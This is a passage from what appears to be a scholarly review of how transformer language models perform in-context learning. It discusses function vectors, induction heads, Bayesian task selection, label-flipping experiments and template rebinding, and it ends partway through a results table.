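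Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, identified the attention heads that produce such a vector. For each task $t$, they averaged each head's output at the last position over many prompts with correct examples. They then shuffled the examples' answers so that the prompt no longer showed the task, replaced one head's output with its average $\bar a^{\,t}$, and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

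$$\text{effect} = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a := \bar a^{\,t}) - P(y \mid \tilde p),$$

where $\tilde p$ is the shuffled prompt. They averaged this effect over tasks and prompts and kept the highest-scoring heads, which were 10 of the 448 heads in GPT-J and 100 of the 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}.$$

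Todd and colleagues added this vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the network, at the last position of a new prompt. The table gives average accuracy on six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and translation into French.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
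| GPT-NeoX | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

These figures count only cues that the model had answered correctly with ten examples, so they measure how much of the few-shot ability the vector restored rather than accuracy on the whole task.

The vector doesn't contain the answer, since the same vector works for Spain and Japan. When Todd and colleagues decoded the capitals vector directly into tokens, they got a mixture of cities, including Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that the layers after it have to recall the answer. The researchers therefore describe a function vector as triggering a procedure rather than carrying it out.

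### Choosing a slot and transforming its filler

If an answer is an operation applied to a slot, a model might represent the choice of slot separately from the operation. Todd and colleagues tested something close to this with lists such as "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France". They extracted vectors for copying the first item, copying the last item, and giving the first item's capital. Then they combined these to make a vector for a fourth task:

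$$v_{\text{last capital}} = v_{\text{last copy}} + v_{\text{first capital}} - v_{\text{first copy}} .$$

The subtraction should remove "first" and leave "last" and "capital". In GPT-J, the combined vector gave the last country's capital 60% of the time without examples. Ten examples gave only 32%, and a vector extracted from the last-capital task gave 15%. The same arithmetic worked fairly well for capitalizing the last word (76%, compared with 91% from examples) but failed for translating the last word into French (6%, compared with 45%) and for giving its antonym (7%, compared with 25%). So models seem to separate slots from operations for some tasks but not in general.

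Longer rearrangements are harder for a single vector. In *Capturing In-Context Learning Dynamics with Task Operators*, Xiong, Sinha and colleagues (2026) compared function vectors with eight ordinary examples on several tasks. They also tested the task operator, their proposed replacement for function vectors. Two of the tasks, Reverse and Deduplicate, rearrange material from the cue, much as templates do. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in the two larger models. Without examples or an intervention, the models got almost nothing right.

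| Model | Condition | Translation | Uppercase | Reverse | Deduplicate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Eight examples | 68.8 | 100 | 67.2 | 76.6 |
| | Function vector | 36.7 | 98.4 | 21.1 | 57.0 |
| | Task operator | 67.2 | 100 | 60.2 | 65.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Eight examples | 71.1 | 100 | 48.4 | 37.5 |
| | Function vector | 64.1 | 50.8 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| | Task operator | 71.9 | 100 | 51.6 | 28.1 |

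Function vectors mostly failed on the two rearranging tasks, although Qwen3-8B's 57.0% on Deduplicate is a clear exception.

The task operator is based on a simple identity. Let $u'$ be what an attention head would output if it ignored the examples, $w$ the share of its attention that goes to the rest of the prompt, and $b$ what it retrieves from the examples. Its actual output is

$$u = w\,u' + b .$$

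Xiong and colleagues averaged each head's $w$ and $b$ over several prompts, then applied the averages to a prompt without examples. A function vector only adds a fixed vector, whereas this operator also rescales what each head already computes from the new cue. It also acts at many token positions. In Qwen3-4B, restricting it to the tokens that are the same in every prompt left Translation accuracy at 67.2% but cut Reverse accuracy from 39.1% to 7.8%.

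We would expect this difference if rearranging requires something like PARSE and GEN, which label every symbol in the cue and return to the example's answer for each new field. A single vector added at one position would have to replace all of those steps, whereas for a capital city it only has to start a recall that later layers can finish.

There is also a theoretical argument that a single vector is too limited. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjectured that a task vector behaves like one example made by taking a weighted sum of the real ones. They derived this for simplified transformers with linear attention, which predict $y$ from $x$ by computing, up to a constant,

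$$\hat y = \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x).$$

Suppose the task is to exchange $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. With two separate examples, the cue $(1,0)$ matches only the first example, so the prediction is correctly $(0,1)$. Adding the examples together gives a single pair with $x = (1,1)$ and $y = (1,1)$, and the prediction is $(1,1)$ for both cues. Weighting the examples differently in the sum doesn't help, because with only one pair every prediction is a multiple of the same $y$. Dong and colleagues call this a rank-one predictor. They designed one-to-one mapping tasks that no such predictor can solve and found that task vectors also failed on them in real language models.

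The conjecture can't fully explain tasks like naming capitals, where one vector gives different answers for different countries. The simplified models learn each mapping entirely from the prompt, but a language model already stores the capitals in its weights.

### A vector tied to its format

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, found that how the heads behind a function vector represent a relation, such as "opposite of", mostly depends on the prompt's format. They presented seven relations in three formats: English word pairs, word pairs in another language, and multiple-choice questions. In four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, function vectors from open-ended word-pair prompts were nearly orthogonal to those from multiple-choice prompts for the same relation, meaning they had almost no direction in common.

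The researchers then looked for heads that did represent relations consistently. They compared each head's outputs across 1,050 prompts and gave it a high score if prompts with the same relation produced similar outputs regardless of format. They called the sum of the top heads' outputs a concept vector. In each model, at most four of the top 20 heads by this consistency score were also among the top 20 by causal effect.

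To compare the two kinds of vector, the researchers wrote prompts with three examples of one relation followed by two English-French translations. For the cue "salty", Llama 3.1 70B normally favoured the French translation and gave "sweet" a probability of only 2%. The table shows which tokens gained the most probability, in percentage points, when they added an antonym vector.

| Prompts that supplied the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
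|---|---|---|
| English word pairs | "sweet", +56 | "sweet", +49 |
| French word pairs | "su", +31, and "dou", +27 | "sweet", +54 |
| Multiple choice | an opening bracket, +53 | "sweet", +35 |

The two French fragments are the beginnings of *sucré* and *doux*, French words for "sweet". The bracket comes before the letter of every answer in the multiple-choice prompts. In the template account, the bracket is a delimiter, so this function vector apparently encoded part of the answer's form along with the operation.

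Opiełka and colleagues chose the heads for consistency, so it isn't surprising that the concept vectors were consistent. It is more informative that these heads were largely different from the ones that cause the model to perform the task. Concept vectors also had very little effect on prompts without examples. They could strengthen a relation that the prompt already showed but, unlike function vectors, could not start the task.

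Todd and colleagues had found function vectors fairly robust to format. Across 20 other prompt layouts, adding the vector raised GPT-J's accuracy on prompts without examples from 6.2% to an average of 40.0%. But those layouts differed only in their prefixes and delimiters, a much smaller change than asking for a letter instead of a word.

### Induction over functions

The shifted sum is a more demanding test because the model has to detect that the examples depart from ordinary arithmetic. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) tested six open models on such sums. The correct answer to the cue never appeared as an answer in the examples, so copying an earlier answer could not work. All six models learned the shift to some extent and improved with more examples. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight examples.

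The researchers then traced the mechanism in Gemma-2 9B with path patching, a form of activation patching in which the replaced activation can affect only chosen later components. They found three groups of heads:

| Heads | Where they act | What they attend to | Proposed function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | the answer in each example | the `=` just before it | record how the answer differs from the expected one |
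| Function induction heads | the final `=` | the answers in earlier examples | retrieve the difference, here +1 |
| Consolidation heads | the final `=`, in the last two layers | mainly their own position and the start of the text | combine the information for the output |

At the `=` in `1+1=3`, the model has already prepared 2 as its prediction, but the next token is 3. A head that attends from the 3 back to the `=` can bring the predicted answer to the position of the actual one, so that the difference between them is available there. At the end of the prompt, the function induction heads retrieve this difference, and the model adds it to the 6 it has prepared for `3+3`.

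The attention pattern is the one used by ordinary induction heads, but what the heads retrieve is different:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{token induction:} &\quad [A]\,[B] \;\dots\; [A] \to [B] \\
\text{function induction:} &\quad [A]\,f([B]) \;\dots\; [C] \to f([D])
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $[B]$ and $[D]$ are the answers the model would normally predict, 2 and 6, and $f(x) = x + 1$. A head that copied the token would return 3. Ye and colleagues describe ordinary induction as the special case in which $f$ is a constant.

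With 16 examples, Gemma-2 9B got 86% of the shifted sums right. When the researchers replaced the outputs of six function induction heads with those from matching prompts with ordinary sums, accuracy fell to 0%, and the model gave the ordinary sum every time. Replacing the outputs of six random heads had little effect. The function induction heads therefore transmit the shift but aren't needed for the addition.

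The "+1" function is spread across several heads. The researchers tested nine heads by adding their outputs to prompts such as `2=2` followed by `3=`, where the natural answer is 3. For an input $x$, one head raised the probability of $x+1$, another lowered that of $x-1$, a third favoured all digits above $x$, and a fourth suppressed $x$ itself. Together the nine heads changed the answer from 3 to 4. When the examples used a different shift, such as +2 or −1, the heads' effects changed accordingly.

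The evidence for the second stage is therefore strong. The first stage is more of a hypothesis, because Ye and colleagues didn't work out how the model computes the difference or what the feed-forward blocks contribute.

The same six heads also mattered for shifting letters in a Caesar cipher, giving the letter after the correct one in a multiple-choice test, and adding in base 8. Base-8 addition shows a limit of the mechanism. The model seems to compute the base-10 sum and then correct it, but the right correction depends on the digits. The table shows how often the model changed the right digits in 100 prompts of each kind, each with 32 examples.

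| Correction to the base-10 sum | Example | Prompts with the right digits changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | `60+16=76` | 93 |
| Both digits | `13+35=50` | 16 |
| Units digit only | `25+16=43` | 14 |

Most of the errors in the last two rows were ordinary base-10 sums. The model could learn a shift from the examples but usually not when to apply it. A high overall score on base-8 addition could hide this failure if most of the test sums needed no correction.

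### Which heads matter more?

Earlier ablations suggested that induction heads are essential to in-context learning, but function vectors give reason to question that conclusion. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They scored each head's induction on repeated random tokens and its function-vector effect by the causal method described above, then took the top 2% of heads on each score.

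The induction heads and function-vector heads did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by only 5 to 15% in the others, but the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high on the function-vector measure. Ablating the top induction heads could therefore also remove heads that matter for a different reason.

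To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads while leaving the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten examples each. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating the remaining induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as ablating random heads, while ablating the remaining function-vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

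The result was reversed for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the improvement between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Induction heads mattered more for this measure in models with more than 345 million parameters, though the difference shrank as the models got larger. So the older and newer studies disagree partly because they measured different things.

The comparison favours function-vector heads because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their causal effect on few-shot tasks and then tested them on other few-shot tasks, while they chose induction heads for an attention pattern on random tokens. Using separate tasks for choosing and testing rules out simple overfitting but doesn't remove this advantage.

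The results also don't settle which heads matter for templates. Most of the tasks asked for a word related to the cue, whereas an answer to Swap contains symbols that an induction head can supply by continuing a filler. Crosbie and Shutova found that blocking only the induction attention pattern made Llama-3-8B worse at recognizing repeated letters. This isn't clear evidence for induction heads either, because the block could also have affected the heads that Todd and colleagues selected, which also attend mainly to the examples' answers.

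The way the two kinds of head develop during training also suggests that they are related. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out as induction heads, but none changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models develop the more complex mechanism. They also consider whether some heads do both jobs, but this fits less well with the damage caused by ablating function-vector heads that have low induction scores.

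Function-vector heads come in more than one kind. In Llama 2 7B, the function induction heads that Ye and colleagues found were all in layers 29 to 31, while the function-vector heads that Todd and colleagues reported were before layer 20. A shift has to act on a sum that the model has already computed, which would explain the later position. By contrast, Wessel found that a function vector can largely replace symbolic induction heads on the ABA and ABB patterns.

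The balance also depends on how a model is built. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the controlled ablations on three models based on the same 3-billion-parameter design. The first was an ordinary 36-layer transformer. The second started with four layers and grew to 36 during training by duplicating layers, which then trained separately. The third had 28 distinct layers and ran eight of them twice, for 36 steps in all.

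In all three models, ablating function-vector heads reduced few-shot performance more than ablating induction heads. But when the researchers ablated larger shares of the heads, losing induction heads hurt the grown and looped models more than the ordinary one. Ten of the grown model's 12 strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers. Duplication had therefore spread an early copying mechanism through the network, which may explain why losing induction heads hurt this model more. An ablation result from one standard transformer therefore can't establish how much transformers in general depend on induction.

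### How far can "template" stretch?

The extended form is easy to write down. If the $i$-th slot of the answer applies an operation $g_i$, the correct continuation becomes

$$g_1(c_{\varphi(1)})\; G_1\; g_2(c_{\varphi(2)})\; G_2 \cdots g_m(c_{\varphi(m)}),$$

which is an ordinary template when every $g_i$ leaves its filler unchanged. This covers the capital of the last country in a list. It also covers letter strings such as `a b c d` → `a b c e`, where three slots copy and the fourth takes the next letter. For a shifted sum, the operation needs two fillers, $g(x, y) = x + y + 1$, but this is a small change.

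The difficulty is where each part of the answer comes from:

| Task | What the examples must determine | What the weights must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Swap | the delimiters and the order of the slots | general abilities to match and copy |
| Capital of the last country | which slot, and which operation | the capitals |
| Shifted sum | the size of the shift | addition, and the ability to shift a number |

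In the first row, the examples and the cue contain everything specific to the answer. In the second row, "France: Paris" doesn't imply that Spain goes with Madrid. The example can only indicate which kind of fact about a country the model should recall.

The claim that one example is enough is weaker when the answer must be recalled or computed. A question with two slots allows only four maps $\varphi$, but there is no comparable list of operations. "France: Paris" fits both "capital" and "largest city", so the answer for Australia could be Canberra or Sydney. Adding "Turkey: Ankara" would rule out "largest city". `3+4=8` fits both "the sum plus one" and "twice the second number". An example like `1+1=3` would rule out the second reading.

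The template account's other main claim, that the procedure works for any symbols, doesn't hold for these tasks either. Replacing the fillers in Swap with random strings leaves the task intact, but the same replacement breaks a task that asks for capitals, because a random string has no capital. This replacement is therefore a practical test of which part of a task is a template. The part that still works belongs to the template, and the rest is an operation that depends on what the symbols mean.

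It therefore seems best to use "template" only for the slots and delimiters and to treat the operation as a separate component. An extended template describes the capitals task accurately, but it specifies only where the answer goes and which word it depends on. The model needs its stored knowledge to get from "Spain" to "Madrid". The shifted sum is an intermediate case because the examples supply part of the operation, the size of the shift. Gemma-2's errors in base 8 suggest that the part supplied by the examples has to be very simple.

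## Does the example build the template or select a stored one?

A model that answers the Swap prompt correctly may have worked out the rule from the example by inferring the order of the slots, much as PARSE does. Or it may have already learned the rule "exchange the two fillers" and needed only enough evidence from the example to select it from the rules it knew.

Under both readings, the model relies on what it learned in training. It may have learned whole rules, in which case the example selects one, or smaller operations, such as matching and copying, in which case the example determines how they combine.

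### Selection as Bayesian inference

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalized the selection reading mathematically in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They assume that every training document has a latent concept, a hidden property that governs how its text continues. For example, short biographies usually give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. A model that predicts such documents well has to infer the concept from the text so far. The same inference lets it continue "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

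The model's prediction is then an average over concepts, weighted by how probable each one is given the prompt:

$$p(\text{output} \mid \text{prompt}) = \int p(\text{output} \mid \text{concept}, \text{prompt})\; p(\text{concept} \mid \text{prompt})\; d(\text{concept}).$$

By Bayes' rule, a concept's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the prompt under that concept. Suppose a concept starts with a probability of 1%, and each example is ten times as probable under it as under the alternatives. Its probability rises to 9% after one example, 50% after two, 91% after three and 99% after four. By then the average is almost entirely one concept's prediction, which is what Xie and colleagues mean by "selecting" a concept. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes an alternative in which the model commits to the most probable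 concept and ignores the rest. The two kinds of model would make different predictions after two examples but nearly the same ones after four.

Prompts don't look much like training documents, since a biography doesn't jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues prove that selection can work anyway. Write $\theta^*$ for the concept behind the prompt, $\theta$ for a rival, $S_n$ for the $n$ examples and $x$ for the cue. Relative to $\theta^*$, the evidence multiplies the rival's weight by

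$$\exp\bigl(n\, r_n(\theta)\bigr), \qquad r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(S_n, x \mid \theta)}{p(S_n, x \mid \theta^*)} .$$

If $r_n(\theta)$ converges to a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. This happens when each example contains enough evidence to outweigh the misleading effect of the unnatural joins between examples. Longer examples help because they contain more evidence per join.

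The proof covers training data from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are much simpler than natural language. Xie and colleagues also trained small networks on synthetic data with five concepts. Accuracy increased with the number and length of the examples. When the training data contained only one concept, more examples did not improve accuracy. In-context learning also failed on prompts from concepts absent from training.

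That last failure follows from the formula, because a prior probability of zero stays zero whatever the evidence. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, state this limit explicitly for tasks with no probability under the training data. They also tested how much the choice of examples matters when a task is familiar. Given eight pairs of countries and sports, Qwen3-235B was 60% accurate when the sports pointed clearly to one rule and 20% accurate when they fitted several. Ambiguous examples should lower accuracy whether a model selects rules or builds them.

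### What happens when the labels are wrong

If examples only help a model find a task it already knows, their answers may not need to be right. Min, Lyu and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), using six language models and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They had each model predict the label from the text or the text from the label, normally with 16 examples. Replacing the examples' labels with random ones typically lowered performance by only 0 to 5 points, with an average loss of 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

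Other changes lowered performance more. Replacing the input texts with unrelated sentences lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most of the conditions Min and colleagues tested. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted labels directly. When the texts were no longer paired with labels, the models did about as poorly as they did with no examples. Min and colleagues concluded that a model may ignore the task defined by the examples and rely on what it learned in training. A post on the Stanford AI Lab blog combines this finding with the Bayesian account.

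This is probably the best behavioural evidence for selection, but *Ground-Truth Labels Matter* (2022) reanalysed the experiments and found that the insensitivity to labels was inconsistent across settings. Min and colleagues themselves reported a loss of nearly 14 points for one combination of model and dataset.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) measured the probabilities models gave to labels as well as their accuracy, and used as many examples as would fit in the prompt. When a model could do the task, random labels nearly always made its predictions worse. The largest model, LLaMA-2 70B, got worse on all nine tasks. On one sentiment task its average log likelihood fell by 0.51. In natural logarithms, this means the correct label typically got about 60% of the probability it would otherwise have had. The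 earlier study could easily have missed such effects, because a model can become much less confident without changing its answer, and because the effects grow with the number of examples and the size of the model.

Kossen and colleagues also devised a task that could not have appeared in any model's training data. They took private messages between two of the paper's authors and asked models to identify who had written each one. All the LLaMA-2 models did better than chance. The models might already have had a general ability to compare writing styles, but they could have learned which style belonged to which person only from the prompt. This is good evidence that examples can supply part of a rule.

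Swapping "positive" and "negative" in the examples put the two sources of information in conflict. The models in the same study followed the swapped labels more often than chance, but they stayed less certain than with normal labels, and further examples stopped helping. With the arbitrary labels A and B, they learned either assignment about equally well. This suggests that the models could learn a new association from the examples without fully overcoming an old one.

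The balance between building a template and selecting a stored one depends on the model. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) found that larger models were better at following flipped labels, although GPT-3 models' accuracy on the original labels fell only to chance, which means they did not adopt the flipped ones. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) reports that instruction tuning had weakened this ability and that further training with arbitrary symbols as labels restored it.

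*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that examples cannot flip labels at all in small models. It reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this measure counts predictions that match both the true label and the inverted one, which is impossible in a two-label task. Better evidence is that only 52 to 53% of predictions on two sentiment datasets matched the inverted labels, which is about chance.

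Recognizing a task and learning its mapping may also involve different components. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies separate attention heads for the two. Ablating the task-recognition heads left the models unable to recognize the set of possible labels, while ablating the task-learning heads mainly made them choose the wrong label. A model could select the general kind of task and still take the details from the examples.

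A model is much less able to ignore the answers in a template task. In a sentiment task, the words "positive" and "negative" already suggest which label goes with which text. When a template is made of random symbols, only the example's answer shows the order of the slots. If a researcher randomized that order in a four-slot template, a model that ignored the example's answer would have to choose among 64 possibilities. Min and colleagues acknowledge that synthetic tasks may depend more on correct answers than the natural-language tasks they studied.

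### Stored templates with new fillers

A model could also select a stored template and still handle new symbols. In *Schema-learning and rebinding as mechanisms of in-context learning and emergence*, Swaminathan, Dedieu and colleagues (2023) propose that a model learns template circuits in training, retrieves one that fits the prompt, and attaches the prompt's symbols to its slots, a step they call rebinding.

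They demonstrate it in a clone-structured causal graph, a sequence model that is easier to inspect than a transformer. The graph has hidden states with learned transitions between them, and each state produces only one token. Several states, called clones, can produce the same token in different contexts. For example, "bank" has different clones in "bank robber" and "river bank".

Suppose the model has learned to reverse lists and contains a chain of states that produces `[ A B C D E ] [ E D C B A ]`, where `A` is an ordinary symbol. Now it processes the example `[ K M N P R ] [ R P N M K ]`. The brackets appear where the model confidently predicts them, so they stay fixed as anchors. At the other positions, the model confidently predicts one token but a different one appears. It keeps the transitions but changes what those states produce, so that `A` becomes `K`, `B` becomes `M`, and so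 on. All clones of a token change together, which keeps the two lists consistent.

The brackets alone don't determine which circuit to use, because circular shifts have the same layout. The model therefore tries the bindings in all compatible circuits at once. The table shows what the example would assign to each slot.

| Stored circuit | Order of slots in its output | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 | Slot 5 |
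|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversal | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | `K` | `M` | `N` | `P` | `R` |
| Circular shift to the right | 5, 1, 2, 3, 4 | `K` or `P` | `M` or `N` | `N` or `M` | `P` or `K` | `R` |
| Circular shift to the left | 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | `K` | `M` or `R` | `N` or `P` | `P` or `N` | `R` or `M` |

Only the reversal circuit gives each slot a single symbol, so its bindings become certain while those of the other circuits remain uncertain. The procedure therefore selects reversal. It runs over the whole prompt, including the cue, and the model then completes the cue with that circuit.

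Swaminathan and colleagues trained such models on 13 operations on lists and matrices, then tested them with symbols that had not appeared in training. With enough hidden states, the models could infer the operation from one example and apply it to the cue. Without rebinding, even a complete example did not retrieve the right circuit. Retrieval was enough on the synthetic data of Xie and colleagues because the test prompts used familiar tokens. So Bayesian retrieval over hidden states bound to fixed tokens cannot explain how a model applies a template to new symbols.

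Rebinding in these models changes the table that links states to tokens. That table is part of the model's parameters, so rebinding is not strictly in-context learning. Swaminathan and colleagues conjecture that a transformer could do the equivalent in its activations by comparing many stored templates with different parts of the prompt, but they did not test this. All 13 tested operations had appeared in training. Rebinding let the models put new fillers into a known order of slots but did not give them a new order.

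### Examples as input to an existing circuit

Wessel used the three-stage circuit for ABA and ABB patterns to look for signs that transformers build the template from examples or select a stored one. Gemma 2-2B is useful for this because it needs several examples, with accuracy on ABA rising from 17% with one example to 99% with ten. If examples assembled the mechanism, new heads might join it as more examples were added.

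All three stages were already detectable with one example. For the two later stages, at least four of the five strongest heads stayed the same from each example count tested to the next, while their influence on the answer grew by up to eight times as examples were added. Llama 3.1-8B showed much the same pattern. The ranking of heads changed more in Qwen 3-4B, but mainly among heads that were already near the top.

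Wessel then tested whether the circuit worked before the model had enough examples to use it well. To do this, Wessel ran a prompt with ten examples and copied the outputs of the circuit's heads into a prompt with one example or none. The table shows Gemma's accuracy in percent.

| Prompt that received the activations | No patch | Symbolic induction heads | Same heads, different tokens in source | Retrieval heads | All available stages | Random heads |
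|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, ABA | 1.0 | 31.0 | 23.0 | 17.5 | 56.0 | 0.5 |
| No examples, ABB | 7.5 | 41.5 | 36.5 | 42.5 | 72.5 | 8.5 |
| One example, ABA | 16.5 | 70.5 | 54.0 | 67.0 | 87.5 | 9.0 |
| One example, ABB | 57.0 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 81.5 | 93.0 | 47.0 |

With one example, patching all three stages raised ABA accuracy from 17% to 88%. With no examples, the prompt was only an unfinished line such as `ks ^ ixe ^`, so Wessel could not patch the symbol abstraction heads, which act on the third item of an example. Patching the other two stages, 16 of the model's 208 heads, still raised ABA accuracy from 1% to 56%. Whether the model repeated the first item or the second depended on the source of the patched activations.

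These totals overstate how much comes from the rule alone. The source prompt had the same cue, so its retrieval heads could carry the answer. Wessel argues against this explanation because patching only the retrieval heads gave 18% accuracy on ABA without examples. But on ABB, patching those heads worked about as well as patching the symbolic induction heads, and in Llama it worked better on both rules. A more convincing test uses a source prompt with different tokens, which can't supply the answer. Patching the symbolic induction heads from such a prompt raised Gemma's ABA accuracy to 23% with no examples and 54% with one. In Llama, these patches worked about as well as those from matching prompts.

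Function vectors give further evidence, because they can't supply the answer to a particular cue either. Wessel added a function vector to Gemma's residual stream in prompts without examples, then ablated one stage at a time.

| Condition | ABA (%) | ABB (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No vector | 1.0 | 11.0 |
| Function vector | 86.0 | 88.5 |
| Function vector, symbolic induction heads ablated | 65.0 | 89.0 |
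| Function vector, retrieval heads ablated | 13.0 | 28.5 |
| Random vector of the same size | 0.0 | 0.5 |

The vector could replace the symbolic induction heads completely on ABB and partly on ABA, but it depended heavily on the retrieval heads. Wessel had also multiplied the vector by 25. At its original size, it raised ABA accuracy to only 2%, and at ten times that size, to 55%. The random vector shows that size alone doesn't produce the effect, but replacing the examples took an unusually strong signal.

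Wessel concludes that examples provide input to a computation already present in the weights rather than specify a new one. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) takes a related view, treating prompts and added vectors within one Bayesian model of concepts learned in training. Wessel's experiments support the claim that the machinery exists before the examples arrive, but building a template from examples would also require existing machinery. Because the circuit handles both ABA and ABB, the model could be selecting one of two stored rules or setting a general copying mechanism to "first item" or "second item".

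A smaller experiment on letter strings provides slight evidence for general parts, because Gemma apparently reused some parts of the circuit in this other task. The strongest symbolic induction head and the strongest retrieval head were the same as for ABA and ABB, but the leading symbol abstraction heads were different. Wessel did not repeat this check in the other two models. Wessel also describes the main task as little more than a three-column table with a copy operation.

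### Counting the templates

The number of possible templates is a strong argument against a stored list. If a question has $n$ slots and the answer may use each slot at most once, the number of non-empty answer orders is

$$N(n) = \sum_{m=1}^{n} \frac{n!}{(n-m)!},$$

where $m$ is the number of slots in the answer. For four slots, this is $4 + 12 + 24 + 24 = 64$. The total then grows very quickly:

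| Slots in the question | Possible answer orders |
|---|---|
| 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 64 |
| 7 | 13,699 |
| 10 | 9,864,100 |

Delimiters multiply these numbers. If a four-slot question has three different delimiters drawn from 30 punctuation marks, there are $30 \times 29 \times 28 = 24{,}360$ ways to choose and arrange them. That makes about 1.56 million templates, before counting any delimiters in the answer. Rebinding could remove this factor by treating delimiters as slots too, but the orders would remain.

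A very large model might have room for ten million short rules, but learning them would be harder, since each order would have to occur often enough in the training text. GPT-4 got 23% of ten-slot prompts right. If those prompts sampled the possible orders evenly, a model that relied on a stored list would need about 2.3 million ten-slot orders to match that score. It seems very unlikely that a model would learn so many arbitrary rearrangements with no everyday use.

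A defender of selection can reply that the model stores general parts and uses the example to set them. To find the order of a ten-slot template, the model can apply one matching operation up to ten times, once for each filler in the example's answer, to find the matching filler in the question. This takes at most $10 \times 10 = 100$ comparisons and can determine any of the 9,864,100 possible orders without comparing the example with each one.

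This reply is right, but it is incompatible with the idea that the model stores whole templates. Xie and colleagues similarly suggested that a model might generalize to some unseen concepts if it learned operations such as copying or reordering separately from meaning. *In-Context Algebra* (2025) provides some evidence that transformers can learn such operations. In that study, transformers trained on algebra problems whose tokens had no fixed meaning developed symbolic mechanisms for solving them.

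Tong and colleagues likewise show that a model can carry out a task with zero prior probability if a plan divides it into familiar steps. In their analysis, each step's errors add to the total, so one unreliable step can spoil the result. They assume someone supplies the plan, but for a template, the example would have to supply it by showing which slot to copy next.

If templates are made of general parts, the Bayesian formula can describe building a template as well as selecting a stored one. When the family of concepts includes every possible setting of the parts, finding the most probable concept is the same as working out the template. The two readings make different predictions only when a prompt requires a combination of parts that never appeared in training.

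### An experiment with held-out orders

A researcher could test this by training a small transformer on templates with four slots that all appear in the answer, in one of 24 possible orders. Training would use the 12 orders reachable from 1, 2, 3, 4 by an even number of swaps of two slots, and testing would use the other 12. For any two places in the answer, every ordered pair of different slots occurs exactly once among the training orders, so the model would be trained on every such pair without seeing a complete test order.

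For the held-out order 2, 1, 3, 4, the only training order that begins with 2, 1 is 2, 1, 4, 3. A model that could use only stored orders might give that answer, but any training order would put at most two of the four slots in the right place. The fillers would need to vary in length so that copying from a fixed distance would fail.

| What the model has learned | Training order, new symbols | Held-out order, new symbols |
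|---|---|---|
| Whole templates tied to particular symbols | fails | fails |
| Whole templates whose slots can take new symbols | succeeds | gives one of the training orders |
| General matching and copying, set by the example | succeeds | succeeds |

Success on the held-out orders would be strong evidence that the network has general parts. Failure would be less informative, because 12 training orders are few enough to memorize, and the network might have learned general operations from more varied training. With six slots, the same kind of split would put 360 orders on each side.

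If the network succeeded, activation patching could test how. In an example with the order 2, 1, 3, 4, a researcher could change the role recorded at the answer's third filler from slot 3 to slot 1. A network that sets each slot separately should then begin its new answer with slots 2, 1, 1. No training template repeats a slot, so a network that selects whole templates would have no stored order that begins this way.

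## What training makes a network apply templates to new symbols?

Smolensky and colleagues ran a related experiment that held out symbols instead of orders. They trained six small networks from scratch on only the Templatic Generation Task. The roughly 280,000 training prompts were of the same kinds as those in GPT-4's baseline test, with one, two or four slots and one, two or four lower-case strings per filler.

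The researchers then tested the networks on new prompts of the same kinds, longer fillers, more slots, and fillers made of upper-case strings. In training, upper-case strings had appeared only in "echo" prompts such as `Q ZW A ZW . Q VI A`, which continues with `VI .`. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over three runs, from the 2024 preprint. The journal's online appendices plot the results of the same experiments.

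| Network | Familiar kinds | Seven-symbol fillers | Seven slots | Upper-case fillers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT | 99.97 | 69.1 | 22.5 | 0.7 |
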